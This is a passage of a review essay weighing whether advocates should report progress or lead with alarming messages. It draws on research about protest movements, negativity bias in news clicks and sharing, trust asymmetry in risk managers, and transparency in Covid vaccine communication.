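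Wins matter most for keeping members. A campaign that never wins tends to lose its most experienced people, who know how to run a meeting and which councillor to call. For example, a group that recruits 20 people a month and loses 10% of its members a month will level off at 200 members, when losses equal recruits. If a few visible wins cut the monthly loss rate to 5%, it will level off at 400. If more alarming publicity instead raised recruitment to 30 a month, with losses still at 10%, it would level off at only 300. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how far a typical win reduces losses, but a campaign that counts only new sign-ups will miss the effect.

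In a survey by Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, more than 100 political scientists and sociologists ranked achievable demands second among the strategic and tactical factors in a movement's success. Extinction Rebellion demanded net zero emissions by 2025, which was close to impossible, and Occupy Wall Street refused to make specific demands, yet both changed public debate. Both also struggled to last. Perhaps outrage is enough to get people to protest at first, but they keep coming back because of wins.

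This fits a theory from sociology. In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970* (1982; second edition 1999), Doug McAdam traced the rise of the American civil rights movement to new political opportunities, institutions such as black churches and colleges, and a change in outlook that he called cognitive liberation. People had to see their situation as both unjust and something they could change together. In *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (1999), his introduction to the second edition, he describes the emotions involved as anger at the injustice and hope that collective action can put it right. He thought a movement was highly unlikely to develop if either perception was missing.

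McAdam's theory supports the optimists less than it first appears to, because he set out to explain how movements begin, while the organisers' claim is about how they last. By 1999 he had also come to think that scholars of movements paid too much attention to opportunity and too little to threat. He argued that in democracies, a perceived threat to a group's interests can set off collective action too. An alarming message can therefore give people a grievance, but their hope has to come from something else.

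A progress report motivates people only if they can trace the progress to something people did. Hearing that the Iran conflict cut emissions this year won't make climate activists feel more powerful. News of the cut that came from wind and solar power is more useful, particularly to people who campaigned for a wind farm. So the argument from motivation supports efficacy messages, and progress reports only when they also work as efficacy messages.

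### Trust and policy

Reporting progress can also protect the policies that produced it. By one consumption-based measure, the share of Americans in poverty fell from 30% in 1960 to 3% in 2016, a period that includes the War on Poverty's programmes. Kenny warns progressives that if they deny this, opponents of welfare can say the system has failed and the government may as well remove it. Rosling similarly warned that people who believe nothing is improving may "lose confidence in measures that actually work."

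Kenny gives a grimmer example of how alarm can affect policy. Fear that the world could not feed its growing population led to research on better crops, but it also led Robert McNamara, then head of the World Bank, to discourage financing health care because fewer deaths would mean a larger population.

*Restoring Human Progress* (Glynn, Secrett and Whitehead, 2026), a University of Cambridge report, examines why so many people worry about climate change but so few reliably support policies against it. One barrier is the belief that "it won't work". In high-income countries, on average, only 32% of people think it is technically feasible to stop greenhouse gas emissions this century while keeping satisfactory living standards. In the G7 countries, most people expect the world to be worse for their children.

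The contrast is most striking in Britain, where territorial emissions fell by 50.4% between 1990 and 2024. Only 26% of people there agree that the country's climate policies have made a meaningful difference to its emissions, and 41% disagree. Because the question was about policies, some of the 41% may know that emissions have halved but attribute the fall to factory closures.

Glynn and colleagues think this disbelief matters more than a lack of fear. They cite an international survey by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, in which support for climate policies was closely linked to beliefs about whether the policies would cut emissions and whether one's own household or poorer ones would lose, but not closely linked to worry about climate change. Glynn and colleagues therefore advise leaders to answer "it won't work" with evidence that "it is already working", rather than with "it must work".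 The survey can't show that this evidence would change minds, because people who already like a policy may be readier to believe that it works. But it does suggest that advocates who talk only about the danger are addressing the belief that matters less to public support.

Ritchie adds that success stories make life harder for politicians, who are most comfortable when a problem seems unsolvable because nobody expects them to solve it. Once one country has removed sulphur dioxide from its coal smoke, or joined others in a treaty to protect the ozone layer, the rest can't claim that doing so is impossible. Bangladesh, though poorer than India, has cut deaths among newborns and infants faster, so an Indian minister can't simply say that India must get richer first.

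Donors are harder to persuade with good news, and the last section described some who wavered when the UN cut its global HIV estimate. Shetty reports the opposite outcome in India, where new data in 2006 put the number of people with HIV at two to three million, well below the UN's figure. UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, corrected its estimate at once, and its former director Peter Piot says that funding for HIV in India then went up. The funding followed a long-term plan, which may explain why it was not cut. Shetty also argues that donors now expect evidence of results as well as need, in which case a falling death toll helps make the case for funding.

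The remaining argument for reporting progress openly is credibility. By Rosling's account, Al Gore told him backstage at a 2009 conference, "We need to create fear!" Gore wanted him to animate a worst-case climate projection, with the line extended beyond the scientific forecasts. Rosling refused to show the worst case without the probable and best cases beside it, and after several more conversations he ended the matter with "No numbers, no bubbles." He wrote that "exaggeration, once discovered, makes people tune out altogether."

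Rosling gave no evidence for that claim, and the same passage partly undercuts it, because he credits Gore for much of the public's good knowledge of climate change. Keeping quiet also differs from exaggerating, since a silent advocate has told nobody anything false. But silence can be exposed too, as it was when Horton disclosed the requests to delay the maternal mortality study. Campaigners could have claimed the best news in decades as their own success, but the front-page coverage also included an accusation that some of them had tried to hide it.

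### The people averages hide

Critics of these writers often accept the figures but object to what they omit. Current Affairs' *Why 'Factfulness' Cannot Save Us* (2021) criticises the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, then $1.90 a day. Someone who lives on $4 a day counts as having escaped extreme poverty, but by Rosling's own analysis one serious illness in the family could return them to destitution. Likewise, 86% of the world's infants received polio vaccine in 2019, but 19.7 million babies a year still went without protection.

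These are good corrections, and a progress report can include them because they are all numbers. Rosling's rule already requires anyone who reports the direction of a trend to report the current level too, and a careful writer can add the trend for the poorest fifth. The objection applies more to careless progress reports than to progress reporting in general.

Some critics doubt that good and bad can be added up at all, and they are harder to answer. When the economist Julian Simon co-wrote a book of 100 encouraging trends from the twentieth century, his widow, Rita Simon, contributed a dissenting preface. She pointed out that the same century brought Nazism, Stalinism and Maoism, and that governments killed at least 170 million of their own people. There is no way to weigh those deaths against longer lives elsewhere. Pinker would have to do so to claim that the world as a whole is better,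 but an advocate can report that measles deaths have fallen without making that comparison.

### Whether progress talk serves the powerful

Current Affairs also regards Rosling's message as comfort for people who profit from present arrangements. He lectured at Coca-Cola, IKEA, global banks and hedge funds, and told business audiences that a "fact-based worldview" would help them find customers. He warned that people who see no improvement may become radicals who support drastic measures, when "the methods we are already using to improve our world are working just fine." The magazine also complains that he had no theory of how change happens. For example, he criticised the United States for lacking single-payer health care, but blamed a mindset and ignored the interests that oppose it.

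The magazine is right about Rosling's sentence. A falling death rate is evidence that something worked, but not that every current method works or that a more drastic one would not work faster. Pinker's account of progress is partly a defence of the existing order, and he is open about his politics. He told Scientific American that contempt for liberal institutions gives an opening to extreme socialism as well as to Donald Trump, and in The Harvard Gazette he wished those institutions had more champions.

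Someone can accept every one of Pinker's charts and still credit trade unions, vaccination campaigns and suffragettes for the progress they show. Activists who refuse to discuss the improvements leave the credit to others, including chief executives, who readily claim it. Some political groups also benefit from this silence, as Kenny's example of welfare shows. He adds that fundraisers who portray Africa as hopeless supply the same picture to people who want to keep Africans out.

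The history of activism fits the optimists' case less well. Rosling noted that progress in human rights and women's education often owes a great deal to activists who believed that things were getting worse. He speculated that they might achieve more if they recognised improvements, but they evidently achieved plenty without doing so. McAdam's theory can explain these activists, because it requires hope that acting together will work, not a belief that the world is improving. A suffragette, for example, could think that her country was in decline and still expect to win the vote.

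### Rare catastrophes

In January 2018 Time magazine ran a cover story on optimists, edited by Bill Gates, and within the month the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock thirty seconds closer to midnight. The clock measures only how worried a panel of experts is. The optimism and the alarm could both have been justified, because a long decline in ordinary harms is weak evidence about the chance of a rare and enormous one.

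If the chance of a nuclear war were one in 100 every year, the world would have about a 49% chance of going 70 years without one. If the yearly chance were one in 1,000, the world would have about a 93% chance. Seventy years without a nuclear war are therefore less than twice as likely at the lower risk, even though the yearly risks differ tenfold, so they are weak evidence about which risk we face. For human extinction, the historical record is no help at all, since nobody would be alive to record it.

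Pinker acknowledges such dangers, telling Scientific American that the world was clearly not on a path to dealing with climate change and that nuclear stability still had vulnerabilities. Trends can also reverse. Steinemann (2025), in *Factfulness*, a retrospective on Rosling's book, judged that the book's fundamental statements remain true but noted that new military conflicts had clouded the outlook.

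People can still report progress against a rare catastrophe if they measure the danger itself instead of counting the years without a disaster. Pinker cites an 85% cut in nuclear stockpiles from their peak. Governments negotiated this cut, and people pressed them to do it. This progress limits the damage a war could do, though a war could start just as easily with the remaining warheads.

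## Whether bad news is noticed and passed on more than good news

Advocates who lead with danger and writers who want them to report progress agree that bad news draws the public's attention more easily than good news. Campaigners hope to use this tendency, and Rosling wanted people to correct for it. Researchers have tested whether it exists by counting clicks on headlines, recording the sweat and heartbeats of people watching television news, and following a text as it was retold from person to person.

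### Clicks on headlines

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, became one of the world's fastest-growing media companies partly by testing headlines on its readers. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. The headlines in each test led to the same story, so researchers can see whether gloomier wording attracts more readers without having to judge whether a good event and a bad event are equally important.

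For *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues registered their hypotheses before receiving the main batch of Upworthy's data. They discarded tests with only one headline, which left 12,448 of the original 22,743. Those tests covered 53,699 headlines, with 2.8 million clicks from more than 205 million views. The researchers used a standard dictionary to count negative words, most often "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and positive words such as "love" and "beautiful".

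In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39% of views. At that rate, 100,000 views produce about 1,390 clicks, so one more negative word adds about 32 clicks and one more positive word loses about 14.

Clicks on different headlines for the same story often varied by much more than that. Upworthy tried four headlines on a story about cannabis, and the best drew 62% more clicks than the worst. The best was an in-joke for cannabis smokers, and a headline promising that the speaker would make both sides angry came second.

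In the invented campaign, the alarming message got 50% more attention than the hopeful one, and the hopeful one did better only if more than 3% of its believers acted. At Upworthy's rate, three extra negative words would give the alarming message a lead of about 7%, and the hopeful message would then do better if 2.2% of its believers acted. Real messages usually differ in more than three words, so the lead may be larger.

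Robertson and colleagues also looked at particular emotions. They predicted that sad, angry and frightening words would all raise clicks, but only sad words did. The table gives the effect of increasing each feature by one standard deviation, a measure of how much headlines typically vary on that feature.

| More of this in the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative words of all kinds | up 1.5% |
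| Sad words | up 0.7% |
| Angry words | no clear effect |
| Frightening words | down 0.7% |
| Joyful words | down 0.9% |
| Length | up about 4% |

Summaries of this study tend to leave out that frightening words in headlines went with fewer clicks, the result that matters most to anyone planning an alarming message. "Negative" covers grief, failure and disappointment as well as danger, so a finding that negative headlines win clicks does not show that warnings do. At Upworthy, a longer headline raised clicks more than any emotion in the table. The evidence on fear is also limited, because the dictionary method scores single words and can't separate a serious warning from a light-hearted headline about a scary film. In a more exploratory analysis, outrage, which the researchers treated as a mixture of emotions, did go with more clicks.

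### Checks on the Upworthy result

Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the archive, reported that randomisation had probably failed in 22% of its tests, all run between June 2013 and January 2014. The most likely cause was a caching service that showed every visitor the same headline for a while and then switched to the next, so the headlines in a test may have reached different kinds of visitor at different times of day. Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

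Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original study's numbers exactly, then replaced its word counts with two large language models' judgements of each headline's tone. Negative headlines still attracted more readers, but positive ones no longer attracted fewer. Cheerful words, rather than good news itself, seem to put readers off, so a progress report in plain language might not lose any readers.

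Both checks used the same archive from Upworthy, an unusual site known for clickbait and for presenting itself as a source of positive news. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms. Negative wording had no effect on average, but its effect varied greatly between platforms, and neither the platforms' content nor their structure explained the differences.

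The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* then reports five experiments with 8,369 people, which tested whether what readers wanted could offer an explanation. Readers who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and they engaged less, even when the topic mattered to society. For readers who wanted enjoyment, the same language could make a headline more appealing. The researchers conclude that platforms differ because they attract different audiences.

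The evidence for this explanation comes from the experiments, since nobody asked the millions of people in the field tests what they wanted from the news. If it is right, gloomy headlines put off readers who are trying to find out whether the danger is real. That is a problem for advocates who lead with danger, because those are probably their most valuable readers.

Not all the field evidence points to zero effect. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* reports that negative language and language about group identity had separate, additive effects in randomised trials of 43,932 headlines. Negative wording evidently wins clicks on some platforms, but results from 398 platforms are a better guide than those from Upworthy to what an advocate can expect on an unfamiliar one.

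### Sweat, heartbeats and frowns

Clicks show which stories people open, but not how they react to them. To study those reactions, Soroka and McAdams (2015), in *News, Politics, and Negativity*, had 63 people aged 18 to 38 watch Canadian television news alone with sensors on their fingers. Skin conductance rises when people are aroused, whether pleasantly or not, because they sweat more and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. The researchers took a slower heartbeat as a sign of attention.

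Viewers in the experiment first saw a dull report on the Toronto film festival, then six of eight other stories in random order. The bad news included a vaccine shortage and a mother who smashed her baby's head on the pavement. The good news included a boy who had survived leukaemia and a politician's new job as an ambassador. A negative story produced on average 0.37 more jumps in skin conductance than a positive one, or about one extra jump for every three stories. Viewers' hearts also beat more slowly during the bad news.

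The bad stories may have been more extreme than the good ones, since an assault on a baby is a bigger event than the appointment of an ambassador. Soroka and McAdams asked 52 students to rate each story from -3 to +3. The four good stories averaged 1.53 above neutral and the four bad ones 1.53 below, which suggests they were evenly matched. But the coders who rated the stories second by second put the good ones only 0.69 above neutral and the bad ones 1.41 below. By that measure the bad news was about twice as far from neutral, so viewers' stronger reactions to it may not show a bias. When Soroka and McAdams compared the better and worse moments within each story, skin conductance still rose with the bad moments, but the difference in heart rate disappeared.

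Soroka then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir. Their 1,156 participants came from 17 countries on six continents, and each watched seven BBC World News stories. On average, skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher during negative stories. However, the bias varied a great deal between individuals and was not statistically significant in every country. University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* gave these exceptions as much weight as the average result, while journalists reported the bias as a fact about people everywhere. Ellwood (2020) noted in *Negative news evokes stronger psychophysiological reactions than positive news* that many participants showed no change as the clips grew more negative.

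The average effect was also small. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, reanalysed the original data and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in negativity raised the change in skin conductance by 0.042 standard deviations at the start of a clip. The effect faded as the clip went on. It was significant in nine of the 17 countries, but may also exist in the other eight, since an average of 68 people per country is too few to detect an effect this small reliably.

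Dubèl and colleagues also repeated the experiment in the Netherlands, with 97 people and four of the original clips: a fire that destroyed a small town in Peru, food shortages in Niger, zoo gorillas released into the wild, and an 11-year-old who makes films. The effect was 0.019, less than half the original, and was not statistically significant, but it also did not differ significantly from the original estimate. Pooling the data from both studies gave a small positive effect of about 0.04. This is weak evidence about the Netherlands, because more than nine-tenths of the observations came from the original study.

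The Dutch participants also rated how aroused they felt on a scale from one to nine, giving the good news 6.45 and the bad news 4.76, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Sensors above their eyebrows showed that they frowned more at the bad news, and they rated it as far more unpleasant. So viewers reliably dislike bad news, but the evidence that it arouses them more is weak.

This variation between people seems to be a lasting trait. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that some consistently leaned more towards negative stories than others. Political views do not seem to explain these differences. *Negativity Biases and Political Ideology* (2020), which compares people in the same 17 countries, gives no strong support to the idea that conservatives react more to bad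 news. An advocate therefore can't easily tell from people's politics who would respond to alarm.

### Sharing in public

People click on stories in private, but sharing a story shows others what they care about. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why fear and anger, which earlier studies had linked to sharing, did not raise clicks at Upworthy. Someone may share a frightening story to warn others or to show which side they are on, without much wanting to read it.

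Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, matched 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post with the posts that linked to them. Users shared negative articles 1.91 times as much as other articles. Negative articles got 98% more Facebook posts and 34% more Twitter posts. Results for sport were mixed.

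This advantage is many times larger than the one Upworthy's readers showed, but the evidence for it is weaker. The articles weren't randomly assigned, so people may have shared negative ones more because they covered more important events. Watson and colleagues controlled for topic and other article characteristics, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also found that negativity raised sharing most when an article was about politicians whom the newspaper's side opposes. Some of the extra sharing therefore comes from people attacking their opponents, and a campaign about a flood or a virus can't count on that sharing unless it gives people an opponent to attack.

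Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, found nearly the opposite. They collected 6.08 million Facebook posts that 97 news organisations in six countries published between 2020 and 2024. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than the rest, with no clear difference in shares. Negative political posts got 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments.

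Watson and colleagues counted how often readers posted articles to social media themselves, while Talaga and colleagues counted responses to posts that news organisations had already put there. People who post links may be unusually drawn to bad news. Talaga and colleagues also did not know how many people had seen each post. If Facebook showed the negative posts to fewer users, those posts would get fewer reactions even if each user liked them just as much. Upworthy's records include the number of views, which is a good reason to trust them more on what attracts people.

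Earlier studies also had conflicting results. Watson and colleagues cite one in which negative political stories from Mexican news sites spread further, and another in which positive New York Times articles were more likely to make the newspaper's "most emailed" list. A study of more than 4,400 Facebook posts from American and British news sources found that the tone of a post had no significant effect on reposting. Whether people share an alarming message more than a hopeful one depends on the platform, the topic and whom the message blames, so an advocate can't assume that they will.

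### Retelling

When people retell news in their own words instead of sharing a link, they may drop the good parts. Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested this in *Bad News Has Wings* by having 154 people pass messages along chains, as in the children's game of whispers. The first person in each chain read four press articles that balanced the dangers and advantages of a topic, then wrote a message for the second person, who read only that message and wrote another for the third, and so on. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people dread, and seven with food additives, which worry them less.

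Messages about nuclear energy became more negative as people passed them along the chain, while those about food additives showed no clear trend. Over the whole experiment, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about additives. People rated the risk of their topic an average of 13 points higher on a 100-point scale after taking part than before, and the rise was about the same for both topics.

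After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also read the four original articles, which were balanced. Those who read the articles distorted 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% in the other branch. But they still passed on mostly negative statements about nuclear energy. Their messages were significantly more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than those of people who had never seen the articles.

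Jagiello and Hills conclude that returning to balanced information did not reduce the bias. That is a little too strong, because the comparison had only seven people in each group and would have missed a moderate improvement. The contrast between nuclear energy and food additives is also shaky, since the two topics differ in many ways besides dread. Prior knowledge seemed to offer some protection. People who knew more about their topic changed their view of the risk less and wrote less negative messages, although the effect on messages was clear only for food additives.

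*‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, an article on storytelling in science communication, describes another retelling experiment with a similar result. People recalled more from stories with negative events than from stories with positive ones, and ambiguous events became negative as the story passed from person to person. If ordinary conversation works like this, an advocate who publishes a balanced account of a dreaded danger has less need to lead with the bad news, because people will emphasise it when they retell the account.

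## Whether bad news is believed and trusted more than good news

People can open a frightening story and repeat it to a friend without believing it. Whether they believe it depends on the claim and on how much they trust its source. The best-known research on trust concerns the people who manage dangerous technologies. Trust asymmetry is the claim that bad events destroy trust in those who manage a risk more than good events build it. The psychologist Slovic (1993) named the idea in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* and wrote that trust "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake".

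### Forty-five events at a nuclear plant

Slovic and his colleagues wrote 45 pieces of news about a fictitious nuclear power plant. Some suggested that it was managed well, with good records for example, and others that it was managed badly, with poor records or employees drunk on the job. Respondents said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much. They had to rate each item as though it were the only event, as Slovic (1998) explains in the record of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*.

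Slovic originally reported only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, used all the answers, on a scale from -7 to +7. Bad events lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good events raised it by 3.07, so the average bad event moved trust about one and a half times as far. The effect varied a lot between events. Giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised trust the most, and failing to support local charities lowered it the least of the bad events.

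Slovic thought that bad events have more effect partly because they are easier to see. An accident or a lie is a specific incident, he argued, but it is unclear how many good events a day of safe operation represents. He saw conflict over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust, and he did not regard distrust as a sign of public ignorance.

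The study has two weaknesses. Respondents predicted how much their trust would change, which people may not do accurately. The good and bad news items may also not have been equally surprising. Most people probably assume that a nuclear plant keeps proper records, so they would learn less from hearing that it does than from hearing that somebody falsified them. Baumeister and colleagues had the same difficulty comparing a lottery win with paralysis.

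### Belief in claims about danger

*Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports three studies of how much confidence people had in scientific findings about possible health risks. People trusted findings of danger more than findings of little danger, whether or not the source was credible. Their confidence also grew with the size of the risk. In the third study, they had more confidence in animal tests that showed a food additive to be harmful than in tests that showed it to be harmless.

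People may have sensible reasons to trust a finding that an additive is harmful more than a finding that it is safe. For instance, one test can establish harm, while proving safety takes many. To avoid this problem, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, worded the same ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit. Broadly, one version gave the percentage of people who are harmed when they do something, and the other gave the percentage who gain from it unharmed. Unpaid American volunteers, who thought the statements came from the news, rated how likely each was to be true on a scale from one to seven.

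The 202 people in the first study rated the hazard versions 4.74 on average and the benefit versions 4.34. A second study with 977 people found a similar gap, 4.59 against 4.16. Fessler and colleagues, like Baumeister and colleagues on negativity bias, explain the gap by evolution. They also acknowledge that someone who mentions a harm is giving a warning, while someone who mentions a gain is offering a tip, so listeners may respond to the implied advice as well as to the fact.

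The gap is consistent but modest. A difference in ratings does not convert exactly into a number of believers, but suppose that 66% rather than 60% of those who noticed the alarming message in the invented campaign believed it. The hopeful message would then prompt more people to act only if more than 3.3% of its believers acted, instead of 3%.

Fessler and colleagues also looked for the bias in legends and beliefs that people have passed on to each other. Coders who did not know the hypothesis found hazards about three times as often as benefits in 220 popular urban legends, and about one and a half times as often in 219 supernatural beliefs from cultures around the world. These counts are weaker evidence about belief than the ratings, because a legend can also survive by being memorable or fun to tell. The counts fit the earlier experiments in which stories became gloomier as people retold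 them.

### What people already think

The main challenge to the trust asymmetry is that people accept news more readily when it fits what they already think. Many people disliked nuclear power and food additives before researchers asked about them. Bad news about a disliked industry therefore has an advantage that does not come from its being bad.

How people respond to news depends partly on their prior opinion. In two surveys on the nuclear and food industries, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. In one survey, the distrustful people also considered bad news more informative than good news.

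To separate the two explanations, White and Eiser (2005) compared the nuclear industry with the pharmaceutical industry, which people disliked less. For *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, they wrote six good and six bad pieces of news and set them in one industry or the other. Bad news again had more effect than good news in the nuclear industry. In their working paper, Eiser and White report that good news about pharmaceuticals raised trust more than bad news lowered it. In the published article, they report only that the asymmetry was weaker for pharmaceuticals and that good news had the greater effect when it concerned a company's general policies.

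White and three colleagues found something similar for food in 2003. Bad news about food colourings had more effect than good news only on people who already had a low opinion of colourings. For vitamins, which people like, good news had more effect. This matters for Siegrist and Cvetkovich's result because one of their studies also used a food colouring.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested both explanations in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, bad events affected trust more than good ones, as in Slovic's study. But people with firm views for or against the food interpreted events to fit those views, and since more Britons were against it than for it, this explained most of the overall result. Among people with no strong view, bad events still had the greater effect. Those people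 had little prior opinion for the news to confirm, so their response is better evidence of a genuine negativity bias than Slovic's average.

Real events also do less damage than "destroyed in an instant" suggests. In the 1980s Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster, and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition grew, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to any new one. But the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes were still a good guide to their later ones.

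This makes alarming messages less useful for winning over opponents. Al Gore gave mostly evidence of danger to people in denial, who have the most to learn from it but are also the most likely to explain it away. Supporters will readily believe a warning, but most of them believed it already. The extra weight of bad news should therefore make the most difference to the undecided.

### False alarms and misses

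Whether an event counts as good or bad news about a manager is not always obvious. Managers who shut down a plant for no reason have made a mistake, but they have also shown that they take danger seriously. Eiser and White therefore borrowed a classification from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint light is really there. A manager faced with signs of danger can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

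| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| The manager acts on the signs | Hit | False alarm |
| The manager dismisses the signs | Miss | All clear |

Researchers asked people how different outcomes at a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers, on a scale from -3 to +3. Each outcome had an open version, in which the managers told the public, and a closed version, in which they did not. In the open false alarm, managers shut the plant down and warned local residents about an incident, but a faulty warning system had caused the alarm. In the closed false alarm, they evacuated employees because of a suspected fire but didn't tell the neighbours.

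Openness made a large difference to trust, with open events raising it by 0.22 points on average and closed ones lowering it by 0.80. Managers who acted on signs of danger also fared better on trust than those who dismissed them. Whether the managers had been right made little difference. Correct judgements lowered trust by 0.19 on average and wrong ones by 0.39, but the gap was not statistically significant.

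The open false alarm raised trust, and by more than an open hit did. Only the closed miss, in which managers overlooked a real danger and then concealed it, damaged trust severely. An open miss did much less damage, even though the example was a toxic leak that happened after managers failed to act on signs of corrosion in a tank. Reassurance earned little trust by comparison. Managers who correctly judged that there was no danger still lost trust if they kept the matter to themselves.

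White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, published two experiments showing this pattern, which they called the "False Alarm Effect". The working paper also reports similar results for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs. When one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people's trust in that doctor fell considerably, and their trust in doctors generally fell somewhat.

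People may have trusted managers more after a false alarm than after a hit simply because they preferred the outcome. A hit meant that something had gone wrong at the plant, while a false alarm meant that the plant had been safe all along. Later work also makes the comparison less secure. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) combined three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. Accuracy, caution and openness all mattered, and together explained on average 43% of the variation in trust, but the evidence on how the three work in combination was weak and contradictory. It is therefore much less certain that people trust a manager more for a false alarm than for a correct warning than that they trust cautious and open managers more, which is fairly safe to say.

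Advocates may not be forgiven for a false alarm as readily as managers who shut down their own plant. The managers lose money by shutting it down, which is some evidence that they are sincere. Advocates usually ask other people to pay for precautions, and may raise funds on the strength of the warning. Eiser and White point out that the public suspects bias in a company that stands to profit from a risky activity, and people could also suspect a charity that profits from alarm. Eiser and White tested only single events, and warn that people who forgive one false alarm will not forgive several in a row.

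### Vague reassurance about vaccines

Covid-19 let researchers test openness on a question people were actually facing. Health authorities wanted people to accept new vaccines and had to decide how much to say about the drawbacks. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half of them Danes and half Americans, to compare vague messages with messages that openly described either good or bad features of a vaccine.

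Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An authority that wanted high uptake in the short term had a reason not to mention the drawbacks, but it would need the public's trust again for the next vaccine.

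Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested what happens when later evidence contradicts a confident message. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group read that it was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that the best research put its effectiveness nearer 40%.

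After the announcement, the two groups were equally trusting and equally willing to be vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty had done no harm. After the contradictory research, trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had heard the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. The announcement was imaginary, and the study measured intentions, not vaccinations. Still, it gives some support to Hans Rosling's warning about exaggeration. The study tested exaggerated good news, but an advocate who overstates a danger runs a similar risk of losing trust when the figures come in lower.

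Candid messages may work best on people who are put off by persuasion. In a British trial in April 2021, researchers rewrote persuasive Covid vaccine messages to set out benefits, risks and uncertainties instead. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers in general found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

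A survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, supports the same conclusion. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of this group felt that key information was missing. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who already doubted the vaccines may have blamed the messages for doubts they would have had anyway.

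An alarming message that stresses uncertainty can reduce trust in its source. In a study published this year, psychologists showed American adults a text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that stressed doubts about vaccines where scientists broadly agree. Among the 2,989 participants, those who read the text thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to be vaccinated, according to LISAvienna, a Viennese life-science organisation. They also had less trust in the health authority behind the text (University of Copenhagen, 2026).

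The most likely reason these results differ from the Danish and American ones is that Petersen and colleagues told people about real drawbacks, whereas the American agency's text exaggerated the doubt. If so, people may penalise a message, cheerful or gloomy, that doesn't fit what they know from elsewhere, rather than simply reward whoever sounds most worried. Neither experiment tested this directly.

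All these experiments concern authorities that hide or disclose bad news. Nobody seems to have tested how hiding good news about progress affects trust in an advocate. But an advocate who does this is in a similar position, because the news is awkward for her cause and other people can publish it.

### Where bad news still has the advantage

Slovic suspected that bad news affects trust more than good news because it comes as distinct incidents. White and Eiser checked this by sorting his 45 items into single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, and general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. They expected policies to matter more, because a policy affects many occasions and so people can learn more about the managers from it. They then wrote new items that differed more clearly in this respect and tested them in a smaller study. The table gives the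 average change in trust in a nuclear plant's managers, and the last column shows how many times larger the change was for bad news than for good news.

| Items | Good news | Bad news | Bad ÷ good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original events (scale -7 to +7) | +2.50 | -5.10 | 2.0 |
| Original policies (scale -7 to +7) | +3.64 | -4.35 | 1.2 |
| New events (scale -3 to +3) | +0.83 | -1.55 | 1.9 |
| New policies (scale -3 to +3) | +1.69 | -1.68 | 1.0 |

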